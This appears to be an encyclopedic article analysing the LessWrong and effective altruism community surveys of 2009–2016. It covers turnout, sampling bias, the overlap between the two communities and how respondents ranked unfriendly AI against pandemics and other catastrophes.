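# LessWrong and effective altruism community surveys, 2009–2016, and what they show about overlap and AI risk

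## The two communities and the surveys they ran

The LessWrong surveys and the EA Surveys are volunteer-run online questionnaires about two overlapping communities. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rational thinking, answered six surveys between 2009 and 2016. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, answered EA Surveys in 2014 and 2015. The results are the main numerical record of how many people belonged to both groups, where they gave money and how they ranked the danger from advanced AI. However, none of the surveys used a random sample, the questions changed between editions, and some years had no survey.

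### LessWrong, effective altruism and their organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, started LessWrong in February 2009. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, he seeded it with his posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. The posts covered probability, errors of judgement, ethics and the long-run future of AI. Regular readers often call themselves rationalists. Registered users earn a score called karma from one another's votes, but many people read the site without an account. The surveys invited these readers too, so a "LessWrong respondent" may be anyone from a prolific author to someone who only reads.

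Effective altruism (EA) formed around charities and advice groups more than around a single website. Two of these organizations, GiveWell and Giving What We Can, come up repeatedly in the survey questions. GiveWell researches charities and recommends a few. For 2013 it recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (which treats parasitic worm infections) and GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor households). Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge 10% of their income. It had 644 members in November 2014, including some students who had pledged 1%.

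The relevant organisations on the LessWrong side are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, works on the risk from advanced AI. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and the 2012 survey lists it under the older initials SIAI. CFAR runs workshops that teach reasoning skills. The LessWrong surveys asked for donations to MIRI and CFAR as one combined sum, so those answers don't show how much went to AI research and how much to workshops. The EA Survey listed the two charities separately.

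### Who ran the surveys, and when

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who posted on LessWrong as Yvain, ran the first survey within months of the site's opening. *The LessWrong Community Census*, the site's index of these surveys, credits him with starting the series. *Survey Results* (2009) reports on 166 respondents.

The next survey came two and a half years later. Alexander explained in *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* (2011) that a comment had referred to "the most recent survey I know of", and that he then noticed that survey dated from May 2009. He kept most of the old structure so that readers could compare the results, and promised an upvote to anyone who took the survey and said so in a comment. He posted it on 1 November, and 970 people had answered by noon on 12 November. After 33 days, the final count was 1,090. That total is 6.6 times the 2009 figure, consistent with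 his remark in *2011 Survey Results* (2011) that the sample had grown more than sixfold.

From then on he ran the survey every year until 2014, and a collaborator known as Ozy helped with the data in 2013 and 2014. The surveys stayed open for different lengths of time, so the raw totals are slightly misleading. The 2012 survey drew 1,195 people in 23 days and the 2013 survey 1,636 in 40. But 1,506 of the 2013 respondents answered within the first 23 days, so turnout over the same number of days rose by about a quarter. The 2014 survey closed after 27 days with 1,503 responses. Alexander argued in *2014 Survey Results* (2015) that another thirteen days at about ten responses a day would have matched the 2013 total. He called that rate generous, since responses tail off, and allowed for a very small decline in readership.

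Nobody ran a LessWrong survey in 2010 or 2015. A user named ingres revived it in 2016 as the "diaspora" survey, meant both for people who had left LessWrong for blogs and other sites and for those who had stayed. It drew 3,083 responses, about twice the 2014 total. Ingres took this as a sign that the community had scattered without shrinking. Because the 2016 survey was aimed at a wider group, the increase does not show that LessWrong's own readership grew.

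The first EA Survey opened in May 2014. Its organisers were Charity Science, an effective altruist charity, and .impact, a volunteer network that later became Rethink Charity. They asked around 40 questions and offered one participant a prize of $250. They also used the answers to start a directory of effective altruists, a public register of donations and a map that helped people find local groups. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reports that the team deliberately divided the work, with Tom Ash collecting the data and Peter Hurford leading the analysis. Ash collected responses until 5 October, when he first saw a draft of the results, and the analysts ignored any that arrived later. The analysts had preregistered four regressions to estimate how several characteristics jointly predicted giving, career, diet and choice of cause. They dropped the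 regressions because people could tick several causes and several groups at once, which made the models hard to build. They published mostly simple tallies and comparisons between subgroups.

The 2014 team posted the survey in most EA Facebook groups and on LessWrong. Animal Charity Evaluators, local groups and Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex shared it with their followers, and it was sent to mailing lists including those of MIRI, CFAR's alumni and Leverage Research, a Bay Area research group. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the umbrella body for Giving What We Can, did not distribute it, which the team attributed to its own poor planning and those groups' needs. Because the survey reached people through LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR but not through the mailing lists of the large poverty-focused organisations, it probably found more rationalists among effective altruists than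 a neutral search would have. The team thought this way of distributing the survey was the best available, but Gregory Lewis and Bernadette Young, who gave feedback on the report, disagreed.

In *Suggestions thread for questions for the 2015 EA Survey*, Moss and Ash asked the community what it wanted to know. The survey opened in November 2015, first to members of the EA Facebook group, who were under strict instructions not to share it. This gave the organisers one batch of respondents whose origin they knew before they spread the survey further. Chris Cundy published the results the following July in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy 2016). There was no EA Survey in 2016. In *The 2017 Effective Altruism Survey* (2017), the organisers apologised for the gap and pointed out that they were all volunteers.

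The table shows the eight surveys in the order they ran. The LessWrong totals match the turnouts listed in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*.

| Survey | Organisers | Results published | Time open | Respondents | Where advertised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2009 | Scott Alexander | May 2009 | — | 166 | LessWrong |
| LessWrong 2011 | Scott Alexander | December 2011 | 33 days | 1,090 | LessWrong |
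| LessWrong 2012 | Scott Alexander | December 2012 | 23 days | 1,195 | LessWrong |
| LessWrong 2013 | Scott Alexander, with Ozy | January 2014 | 40 days | 1,636 | LessWrong |
| EA Survey 2014 | .impact and Charity Science | by March 2015 | May to 5 October 2014 | 1,146, of whom 813 effective altruists | EA Facebook groups, LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, mailing lists, personal contact |
| LessWrong 2014 | Scott Alexander, with Ozy | January 2015 | 27 days | 1,503 | LessWrong |
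| EA Survey 2015 | .impact | July 2016 | from November 2015 | 2,904, of whom 2,352 effective altruists | EA Facebook group first, then more widely |
| LessWrong 2016 ("diaspora") | ingres | May 2016 | — | 3,083 | LessWrong, with readers of related sites also in view |

A dash means that the results post gives no duration. Only in 2014 did both communities hold a survey in the same calendar year.

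### When the questions appeared

The first survey, in 2009, already included questions touching on AI. Alexander asked when the Singularity would happen, meaning roughly the point when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. He also asked whether respondents found Yudkowsky's or Hanson's account of it more convincing, and how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. These questions don't measure worry about AI, because a respondent could expect superhuman machines by 2060 and look forward to them, or expect a catastrophe but have a plague in mind. The word "Singularity" was also open to interpretation, and after the 2016 survey ingres listed a definition among the things to add next time.

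The catastrophe question, introduced in 2011, had respondents choose the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The options included unfriendly AI, pandemics, nuclear war and environmental collapse. In 2014 Alexander added two questions on which respondents rated MIRI's effectiveness and their agreement with its mission, each from 1 to 5.

The published results first included donations in 2012, with figures for total yearly giving, combined giving to the Singularity Institute and CFAR, and giving to charities that fight ageing. In 2013, a question about other charities working on existential risk replaced the one about ageing. The closest question in 2009 was whether aid to Africa does good. Of the 146 people with an opinion, 24 thought it was almost always good, 42 thought it was almost always bad, and 80 said it could help in a few well-run cases.

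The LessWrong survey first asked about effective altruism in 2013, some months before the EA Survey existed, with a yes-or-no question about whether the respondent was an effective altruist. The 2014 survey asked separately about identifying as an effective altruist and taking part in the community. The LessWrong surveys of 2009, 2011 and 2012 did not directly measure the overlap, though some of their respondents may have shared the movement's ideas.

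Both EA Surveys asked about causes and about donations in the previous calendar year. The 2014 survey had respondents tick any causes they supported, and listed "Existential risk (artificial intelligence)" separately from other existential risks. In 2015 respondents rated causes by priority, one of several wording changes that complicate comparison over time.

### What survives of the raw data

Individual answers, not just published totals, are available for every survey in the table. Alexander released a spreadsheet after each of his surveys, and copies for 2009 and for 2011 to 2014 are still online. Ingres published a dataset and a machine-readable questionnaire for 2016. The EA Survey team put its data for both years in public GitHub repositories.

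Some of the public files omit respondents who chose to keep their answers private. Alexander removed 12 in 2009 and 160 in 2011, leaving 930 of the 1,090 respondents in the 2011 file. He also warned in 2009 that others would probably get slightly different numbers, because he had rounded many muddled write-in answers to the nearest category by hand. A small mismatch between a published percentage and a recalculated one is therefore expected and need not mean that either is wrong.

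### Four terms from survey research

Suppose a librarian wants to know how much the people of a town read, so she leaves a stack of forms on the front desk and counts what comes back. This is a convenience sample, because she has asked whoever was easy to reach. A better survey would use a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure that gives every resident a known chance of selection, such as a register of all addresses from which she picks at random. Her forms also suffer from self-selection, since keen readers are more likely to fill one in than other visitors. Some people who fill one in will leave the income question blank, which is called item non-response.

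All the surveys here are convenience samples, because neither community had a complete list of members to sample from. Hurford and colleagues note that a pollster knows where Americans live, but it is hard to know who is an effective altruist without asking first. Giving What We Can's membership roll and the EA Facebook group each covered only part of the movement. LessWrong's registered accounts leave out readers who never signed up and include people who stopped visiting years ago.

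A larger sample does not remove self-selection bias. The LessWrong sample grew from 166 respondents in 2009 to 1,090 in 2011, yet Alexander observed that most of the average probability estimates had moved by only a point or two. He took this as support for treating them as prevailing rationalist opinion. The stability makes a fluke unlikely, but it cannot rule out a lasting bias, because both surveys recruited through the same website and appealed to the same sort of volunteer. If people who care about the far future are more likely to respond, they will be overrepresented in both samples. The promised upvotes may have added another bias, since only people with an account could collect them.

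Item non-response can change a percentage a good deal. In 2011, 406 of the 1,090 respondents skipped the question about karma and another 165 reported a score of zero, which left 519 who Alexander could be sure had posted on the site. Of the 813 effective altruists in the 2014 EA Survey, 498 said they were male and 149 did not answer. Men make up 61% of the whole group, or 75% of those who answered, and Hurford and colleagues use both figures. LessWrong's results from 2012 onwards are mostly percentages of all respondents, including those who skipped the question, which makes every option's share slightly lower.

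### From 2,408 page loads to 813 effective altruists

Hurford and colleagues explain in the body of their report on the 2014 EA Survey that 2,408 unique visitors loaded the survey page, and that opening and closing it was enough to create a blank record. The report's summary gives 2,408 as the number of people who took the survey. Of the visitors, 1,146 (47.6%) answered the key question, "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" 333 said no and 813 said yes, and the published findings are based on the 813 who said yes.

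The remaining 1,262 visitors never answered the key question. Many may have glanced at the page and decided that a survey of effective altruists was not for them, but others may have been effective altruists who found it too long or too personal. The analysts could not tell how many were in each group. The survey included responses from between 39% and 100% of the effective altruists who reached the page, depending on whether all or none of the 1,262 were effective altruists. Neither extreme is likely, and the range does not account for effective altruists who never clicked on the link.

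The words "however loosely" made the description easy to accept. Among those who answered both questions, 11 people accepted it even though they had never heard the term "effective altruism". The label still meant something to people who knew it, since 171 of the 966 who had heard of effective altruism said it did not fit them.

*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* reports 2,904 "sincere" respondents, of whom 2,352 considered themselves effective altruists. The comparable figure for 2014 is 1,146, because the 2,408 also includes everyone who opened the page and left. By this count, the number of respondents grew to about two and a half times the 2014 figure, and the number of self-described effective altruists nearly tripled.

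## How many people belonged to both communities

Nobody counted the people who belonged to both communities, because nobody had a full list of either. Survey organisers instead collected indirect evidence by asking respondents whether they called themselves effective altruists, took part in the effective altruism community, belonged to particular groups, or had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Any of these questions could be used to classify someone as both a LessWrong rationalist and an effective altruist, but each would give a different group of people.

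A programmer who reads LessWrong and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation every year might well call himself an effective altruist. But if he heard about effective altruism from a friend and has never joined a group or gone to a meeting, only the question about the label would count him in the overlap. A medical student who found effective altruism through a LessWrong link in 2011 and now runs an effective altruism society would count as a LessWrong recruit in the EA Survey, although she no longer reads the site and would probably never see a LessWrong survey.

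### Calling oneself an effective altruist, and taking part

In 2013, 468 of the 1,636 LessWrong respondents said they were effective altruists, 883 said they were not, and the rest left the question blank. The yes answers make up 28.6% of all respondents, or about 35% of the 1,351 who answered the question.

The 35% is the better estimate if the people who skipped the question would have split the same way as those who answered it. Many of them probably skipped it for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. On the same survey, 277 people skipped a question about starting a business and 225 skipped one about giving blood, so a couple of hundred respondents seem to have skipped many of the optional questions. But someone who has never heard of a movement may be more likely to skip a question about it than to answer no. The share of effective altruists in the whole sample could range from 28.6%,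 if none of the people who skipped the question were effective altruists, to 46%, if all of them were.

In 2014, identifying as an effective altruist and participating became separate questions. *2014 Survey Results* lists 422 people who identified as effective altruists and 191 who participated. Ingres kept both questions in 2016. The table gives each result as a share of all respondents and as a share of those who answered the question.

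| LessWrong survey | Question | Yes | No | No answer | Yes, of all respondents | Yes, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Effective altruist? | 468 | 883 | 286 | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| 2014 | Identify? | 422 | 758 | 323 | 28.1% | 35.8% |
| 2014 | Take part? | 191 | 987 | 325 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| 2016 | Identify? | 665 | 1,030 | 1,388 | 21.6% | 39.2% |
| 2016 | Take part? | 314 | 1,390 | 1,379 | 10.2% | 18.4% |

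The published counts for 2013 add up to 1,637, one more than the number of respondents, which makes no difference to the percentages.

Alexander remarked in 2014 that the numbers were largely the same as the year before, despite what he called impressive outreach by effective altruists. This is true whichever base is used for the percentages. The 2014 survey also added a question about participation in the effective altruism community. 191 respondents said they took part, so at least 231 of the 422 self-described effective altruists did not report doing so. The ratio was similar in 2016, when 314 respondents reported taking part and 665 identified as effective altruists.

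LessWrong respondents could also be barely involved in the community. In 2014, 528 of the 1,503 respondents described themselves as lurkers, who read without an account, and 1,163 said they had no in-person contact with the LessWrong community. So at most 191 people in that sample could have been active in both communities, and the real number was probably much smaller.

Among people who answered the question, the share identifying as effective altruists rose from 35.8% in 2014 to 39.2% in 2016, and participation rose by about two points. Ingres's comparison gave larger increases, about 11 points for identification and nearly six for participation, because it used the 2014 percentages as published. Alexander had calculated those percentages, including the 28.1% for identification, from everyone who took the survey, while ingres counted only those who answered the question. Ingres did warn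 that the 2014 percentages did not add up to 100, which made the comparison hard to trust.

Dividing by all 3,083 respondents would show a fall from 28.1% to 21.6% instead of a rise, but this comparison is even less fair, because most of the people who didn't answer had probably given up on the questionnaire, which took the median respondent about 40 minutes. 1,388 people skipped the question about identifying as an effective altruist, and nearly as many (1,333) skipped the one about whether they knew what effective altruism was. The safest conclusion is that somewhat more than a third of the LessWrong respondents who reached these questions accepted the label in all three surveys, and that the share may have risen slightly by 2016.

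Many LessWrong readers understood effective altruism and liked it but did not count themselves as members. When ingres asked for an overall opinion of the movement in 2016, 1,344 of 1,701 people (79%) chose "positive" or "mostly positive", twice the proportion who called themselves effective altruists. Nearly nine in ten said they knew what effective altruism was.

### Effective altruists in the rationalist groups of 2016

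Ingres also asked which sites and groups respondents were active in, and counted the effective altruists in each. Of 354 people active on LessWrong, 136 (38%) identified as effective altruists, as did 343 (41%) of 837 active readers of Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. Both shares are close to the overall 39%, so the wider reach of the 2016 survey probably did not change the identification rate much.

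The share of people who called themselves effective altruists varied more between smaller groups. It was about half among those who went to LessWrong meetups (109 of 216) and half among those active in the rationalist community on the blogging site Tumblr. The share was 59% among members of rationalist Facebook groups and 25% (19 of 77) in the LessWrong chat room on the freenode network. People who met face to face, or talked on a site where they usually go by their own names, seem to have been more likely to be effective altruists than those who talked in anonymous chat rooms. However, some of the groups were very small, and the counts cannot be added together because one person could be active in several groups.

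Ingres also listed one effective altruist group, the Effective Altruism Hub, a website that hosted member profiles and a register of donations. Of the 99 respondents active there, 86 identified as effective altruists and 13 did not. Measuring the overlap by Hub activity gives a much smaller figure than measuring it by self-identification, since only 86 of the 665 respondents who identified as effective altruists were active on the Hub.

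### How effective altruists first heard of the movement

The EA Surveys asked effective altruists how they had found the movement. The 2014 survey asked, "How did you first hear about 'Effective Altruism'?" and allowed one answer per person. Hurford and colleagues report that 255 of the 813 effective altruists (31%) named LessWrong. Friends came next with 119, followed by Giving What We Can with 82. Excluding the 68 people who did not answer, LessWrong's share was 34%.

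Respondents also reported what had been important in getting them into effective altruism or changing their actions in its direction, and could choose as many influences as they liked. LessWrong again came first, with 316 people, ahead of GiveWell with 267 and personal contact with 237. At least 61 of those 316 had first heard of effective altruism somewhere else. Adding the 316 to the 255 who first heard of it through LessWrong would count many people twice. The number who either discovered the movement through LessWrong or were drawn further in by it is between 316 and 571, and the published totals do not allow a narrower range.

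Neither question asked whether the person still read LessWrong. The figure for people who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong leaves out readers of the site who first heard of it from a friend, and it includes people who followed one link and never returned. It is better evidence of how people found the movement than of how many rationalists were in it. The survey was also promoted unevenly, which probably makes the figure too high.

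Hurford and colleagues looked for support in an earlier survey by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. In its *Impact survey evaluation*, 80,000 Hours (2014) analysed 206 responses from its users, collected between 7 January and 7 February 2014. Of these respondents, 165 called themselves active supporters of effective altruism and said how they had first encountered its community. Hurford and colleagues reported that the most common answer was the Centre for Effective Altruism, followed by LessWrong. They argued that LessWrong's high place in a separate survey made it less likely that their own figure was due to oversampling.

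The ranking depends on how one groups the answers. 80,000 Hours listed itself first, with 34 people, then Giving What We Can, then LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI as a single entry, adding that LessWrong was the most important of the three. LessWrong comes second only if 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can count as one source, which is reasonable to the extent that both belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The sample was also unusual, because 80,000 Hours had aimed the survey at people who had changed their career plans, and it warned that its own name and that of Giving What We Can would come up too often. That bias works against LessWrong, so its high position supports the view that it was a major source, but not any particular percentage.

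In their comments, users who discovered effective altruism through LessWrong, or through a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, often said they became fully involved only after following a link to 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can or GiveWell.

There is much less evidence of people moving from effective altruism to LessWrong. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, 373 respondents said they had found the site through a link on another blog, and many named the source. Thirty-three named the blog Common Sense Atheism, while only two named GiveWell and two named Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion forum. Some of the 241 people referred by a friend may have heard about the site from an effective altruist, and many readers had arrived before the movement had much of an audience. Even so, the surveys suggest that far more people came to effective altruism through LessWrong than the other way round.

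### LessWrong's smaller share in 2015

The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell to 20% in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*. LessWrong was still the most common answer, ahead of personal connections (11%) and books, articles and blog posts (11%). Another 20% of respondents did not answer. Among those who did, LessWrong's share was about 25%, compared with 34% the year before.

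The number of people who named LessWrong rose from 255 in 2014 to about 470 (20 per cent of 2,352), while the number who named some other source almost tripled, from 490 to roughly 1,400. The fall in LessWrong's share therefore gives no reason to think that people had stopped coming through LessWrong. The survey reached many more people who had come by other routes, either because the movement had grown or because the organisers had found parts of it that they missed in 2014. The change in answer options may also have played a part, since someone who read about effective altruism in a LessWrong post might have chosen "Book/article/blog post".

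Dan Keys, commenting on the 2015 results, pointed out that 37% of respondents had first got involved that year and another 24% in 2014. *EA Facebook New Member Report* (Larks, 2015) gives some idea of where newcomers were coming from. That summer, the moderators of the EA Facebook group messaged almost everyone who joined in one month to ask where they had first heard of effective altruism. Of about 371 people, 216 replied. Twelve per cent named LessWrong or a closely related source, a category that included CFAR, MIRI, Slate Star Codex, Yudkowsky and his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Friends accounted for 28%, and Peter Singer for 12%.

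Larks took this as evidence that LessWrong's strong result in the 2014 EA Survey was not due only to where the organisers had advertised. It is good evidence that LessWrong mattered, because the moderators approached every new member in the same way. But 12% for a group of rationalist sources combined is well under half of the 31% for LessWrong alone in the EA Survey. Oversampling in the EA Survey may explain part of the difference, and the passage of time another part.

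David Moss, one of the EA Survey's analysts, leaned towards timing as the explanation, suggesting that people who joined the movement near its beginning were more likely to have come through its first organisations. He compared the new members with a random sample of the Facebook group that his team had surveyed. LessWrong's share was about 10% among the new members and 20% in the random sample, while Giving What We Can's was under 1% and 14%. His explanation is plausible, but only 28 people in the random sample replied, so the 20% for LessWrong represents five or six people.

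### Why the two percentages are not interchangeable

The share of LessWrong readers who are effective altruists is different from the share of effective altruists who read LessWrong. Both shares count the people in both groups, but the first is a fraction of all LessWrong readers and the second is a fraction of all effective altruists. The LessWrong figure of 35% and the EA Survey's 31% therefore do not show that about a third of each community belonged to the other.

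Suppose 600 of 2,000 effective altruists read LessWrong. That is 30% of effective altruists, however many other readers the site has. The share of LessWrong readers who are effective altruists does depend on the number of other readers, as the first three rows of this invented example show.

| LessWrong readers | Effective altruists | People in both | Share of readers who are effective altruists | Share of effective altruists who are readers |
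|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 30% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 10% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 3% | 30% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 10% | 5% |

The last row shows the reverse case, in which the movement grows to 12,000 people without gaining any LessWrong readers. The site then looks much less important to effective altruism, even though the share of its readers who are effective altruists is the same as in the second row.

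The general rule is short. Let R be the number of LessWrong readers, E the number of effective altruists and B the number of people who are both. The share of readers who are effective altruists is B/R, and the share of effective altruists who are readers is B/E. Dividing one by the other cancels B:

(B/R) ÷ (B/E) = E/R

So calculating either share from the other requires knowing the relative size of the two communities. When both shares are known, their ratio gives that relative size, which can be used to check whether the survey results are consistent.

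This check assumes that 35% of LessWrong readers were effective altruists, as in the 2013 survey. The share of effective altruists who read LessWrong is assumed to be 34%, using the share who had first heard of the movement through the site in 2014 as a rough substitute. Since the two shares are almost equal, the number of effective altruists (E) and the number of LessWrong readers (R) should be almost equal too. Hurford and colleagues quote an estimate by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists worldwide, so LessWrong would have had between one and two thousand readers. But 1,636 people had answered the 2013 survey. At least four in five readers would have had to take part, and at the lower end of Todd's range there would have been more respondents than readers.

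At least one of the inputs must be wrong. The stand-in is crude, because some effective altruists read LessWrong but didn't discover the movement there. Replacing it with the 41% who said LessWrong had drawn them further in raises the estimated readership to between about 1,200 and 2,400, which still requires an implausibly high response rate. Todd may also have defined effective altruists more strictly than LessWrong respondents did. The 35% is the most likely problem, because people who finish a long community survey are probably more involved than the average reader and may be more willing to adopt the label of a neighbouring movement. If so, the proportion of effective altruists among all LessWrong readers was lower than any of the surveys suggests.

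The same rule helps explain why the figures moved in opposite directions. The share of effective altruists who first encountered the movement through LessWrong fell by about nine percentage points between 2014 and 2015, while the share of LessWrong respondents who identified as effective altruists rose slightly between 2014 and 2016. Both can happen if effective altruism was growing faster than LessWrong's readership, even if nobody left either community.

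### Are the counts at least a minimum?

A percentage from a convenience sample can be badly wrong in either direction, but a count still gives a rough minimum. If 468 people said on the LessWrong survey that they were effective altruists, then at least about 468 such people existed, however unrepresentative they were. Hurford and colleagues posted their results on 17 March 2015, and Gregory Lewis replied the same day that most of the data could not be interpreted. Four days later another commenter asked him why the data were not useful at least for counting.

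In the forum thread *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists Results*, the commenter said the survey had considerably tightened his lower bounds on total donations and on the number of "Less Wrong EAs". He also thought these minimum counts would stay useful longer than percentages. The answers were already about a year old, and even a perfect description of the movement's make-up in early 2014 would soon be out of date. Most of the counts could be expected to rise, so a minimum from 2014 would probably still hold.

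Lewis agreed that the survey could provide lower bounds but said that, with a couple of exceptions, he had not found them very surprising or informative. He added that it was good if other people had learned more from them.

A lower bound holds only if, among other things, nobody is counted twice. The EA Survey saved people's answers each time they moved to a new page, so someone who gave up and started again later could leave two records. Tom Ash explained in the same thread that he had searched for repeated names and email addresses, checked the matches by hand and deleted a small number. He had chosen not to record IP addresses, to protect privacy, so a person who answered twice without giving a name could have gone undetected. Another commenter worried about people who click at random, and the 2014 EA Survey had no question to detect them. Correcting for these problems might lower a count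 by a few per cent, but is unlikely to remove hundreds of people.

Adding the surveys together would produce a larger error, because it could count the same people more than once. Half of the 2014 LessWrong respondents said they had taken a LessWrong survey before, so the 468 effective altruists counted in 2013 and the 422 counted in 2014 can't be treated as 890 different people. The 316 from the EA Survey can't be added to the LessWrong figures either, since the same person could have taken both surveys. When samples overlap, the safe minimum is the largest single count.

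The true number in 2013 and 2014 was probably higher, because the two communities' surveys seem to have reached somewhat different people. Hurford and colleagues compared the effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey with those who reached the EA Survey through its LessWrong link. The first group averaged 25 years old and was 46% students, while the second averaged 27 and was 33% students. The year between the surveys explains only part of this difference, so each survey probably missed people whom the other found. Hurford and colleagues counted 432 effective altruists in the LessWrong data, while Alexander had reported 468. The code notes in .impact's *The 2014 EA Survey* show that they used the public file, which probably left out respondents who wanted their answers kept private. In both versions of the data, effective altruists made up 35% of those who answered the question.

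The significance of a minimum overlap of 468 people depends on the size of the effective altruism movement. If Todd was right that there were at most 2,000 effective altruists, at least 23% of them were LessWrong respondents, which is important evidence about the movement's origins. If 10,000 people would have accepted the label, the minimum share falls below 5%. Todd's range looks low for the loose sense of the term, since 813 people accepted it in the 2014 EA Survey and 2,352 did a year later. Lewis's judgement therefore seems right for most purposes. The counts rule out an overlap of only a few dozen people, but they set no upper limit on it and do not show what proportion of either community it made up.

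The minimum also depends on how "rationalist" is defined. In the 2016 survey, 665 respondents described themselves as effective altruists, but only 136 of them were active on LessWrong itself.

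## How LessWrong readers ranked the danger from AI

The best record of what LessWrong readers believed about AI risk is the catastrophe question, in which respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely. It appeared in every LessWrong survey from 2011 onwards. Each time, an engineered pandemic came first, and between 13% and 18% of respondents chose unfriendly AI. But hundreds of people who thought some other disaster was most likely still agreed with MIRI's mission.

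### The question and its answers

The question was "Which disaster do you think is most likely to wipe out greater ..." Ingres kept the wording in 2016. Respondents chose from eight disasters or wrote in their own, and the 2014 write-ins included ennui and Tumblr. "Nanotech" on the list meant "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
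|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (engineered) | 194 (17.8%) | 272 (23.0%) | 374 (22.8%) | 310 (20.6%) | 355 (22.5%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.5%) | 233 (14.2%) | 244 (16.2%) | 271 (17.2%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (13.9%) | 155 (13.1%) | 210 (12.8%) | 239 (15.8%) | 326 (20.6%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (13.3%) | 171 (14.5%) | 251 (15.3%) | 218 (14.5%) | 252 (16.0%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12.3%) | 137 (11.6%) | 175 (10.7%) | 151 (10.0%) | 136 (8.6%) |
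| Pandemic (natural) | 89 (8.2%) | 99 (8.4%) | 145 (8.8%) | 113 (7.5%) | 120 (7.6%) |
| Asteroid strike | 46 (4.2%) | 43 (3.6%) | 65 (3.9%) | 64 (4.3%) | 64 (4.1%) |
| Nanotech | 46 (4.2%) | 49 (4.1%) | 57 (3.5%) | 47 (3.1%) | 18 (1.1%) |
| Chose any of these eight | 985 | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 | 1,542 |
| Unfriendly AI's share of those | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The percentages in brackets are the published ones, except that Alexander's 2011 figure for environmental collapse is corrected from 12.3% to 13.3% (145 of 1,090 votes).

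The last row is the fairest comparison between years, because Alexander's percentages include people who skipped the question and ingres's do not. Ingres reported that unfriendly AI had gained one percentage point since 2014, but among people who chose one of the eight disasters, its share was 17.6% in both years. The share who chose nuclear war still rose on this measure, from 17.2% to 21.1%. Ingres wondered whether new respondents or world events explained the increase.

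The largest change in the share choosing unfriendly AI was the drop from 18.3% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2012. With random samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty. But these samples were not random, and Alexander estimated that only about 500 of the roughly 1,200 respondents in 2012 had also taken the 2011 survey. The drop may therefore reflect a change in who answered more than people changing their minds.

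Unfriendly AI came second in 2011 and 2014 and third in the other years. The ranking looks closer than it was because the surveys split pandemics into two options, natural and engineered. Their combined share was 26% of respondents in 2011 and between 28% and 32% in each later survey, well ahead of everything else. In 2011, engineered pandemics got only 14 more votes than unfriendly AI, but the two kinds together got 103 more.

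The 2009 survey also seems to have asked about types of risk. A commenter on *Survey Results* was perplexed by a respondent who thought an asteroid strike was the most severe existential risk but gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century. The comment doesn't include the question's wording or any totals, so the comparison has to start in 2011.

### The likeliest disaster, the worst one and the one to work on

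A question that allows one choice shows which of the risks each respondent ranks first, but not how worried they are about any of them. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe this century, with 3 percentage points from unfriendly AI. She chooses unfriendly AI. Ben thinks the chance is 30%, with 16 points from engineered pandemics and 14 from AI, so he chooses pandemics. The published totals would count Anna but not Ben as concerned about AI, although he thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly five times as likely as she does.

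The question also leaves out how bad each disaster would be. Alexander blurred likelihood and severity in *2011 Survey Results* when he called engineered pandemics the "most feared" of the possible existential risks. A reader replied that the question asked for the most likely disaster, and that someone could consistently think unfriendly AI half as probable as nuclear war and a thousand times as bad. That person would expect 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 times as much harm from AI, but the correct answer would still be "nuclear war". The respondent with the asteroid may have been consistent in the same way, because an asteroid could be the most severe disaster on the list and also one of the rarest, with something else accounting for most of the 30% chance of not surviving.

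Whether a risk is worth working on also depends on how much difference the work would make. Another commenter in 2011 argued that an altruist need not worry much about a disaster that nobody can prevent, or one that sensible and well-funded people are already preventing. A smaller risk that almost nobody works on could deserve more attention. The reply was that good prevention should already have lowered one's estimate of the risk. That is true, but the argument still holds, because the largest risk can remain the largest even when work on it is well funded, and there may be little left for the next volunteer to do.

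This disagreement came up again when pandemics led the list in 2014. A commenter on *2014 Survey Results* noted that pandemics had also led in earlier years, but that as far as he knew the community had done almost nothing to prevent them. He resolved to do more that year than just comment. Someone replied that the United States spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on AI risk, and that a typical LessWrong reader had little to add. In this person's view, the World Health Organization could handle pandemics while readers worked on neglected risks. Others objected that anyone can donate money, and that better medical care in poor countries might stop new diseases from spreading. The first commenter agreed that this would help, but thought it was a slow and indirect way to prevent a pandemic.

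The two sides in that exchange disagreed about what to do given that pandemics were the most likely catastrophe, not about the survey result. The catastrophe question did not cover what to do. The EA Surveys came closer, with a question about which causes people supported.

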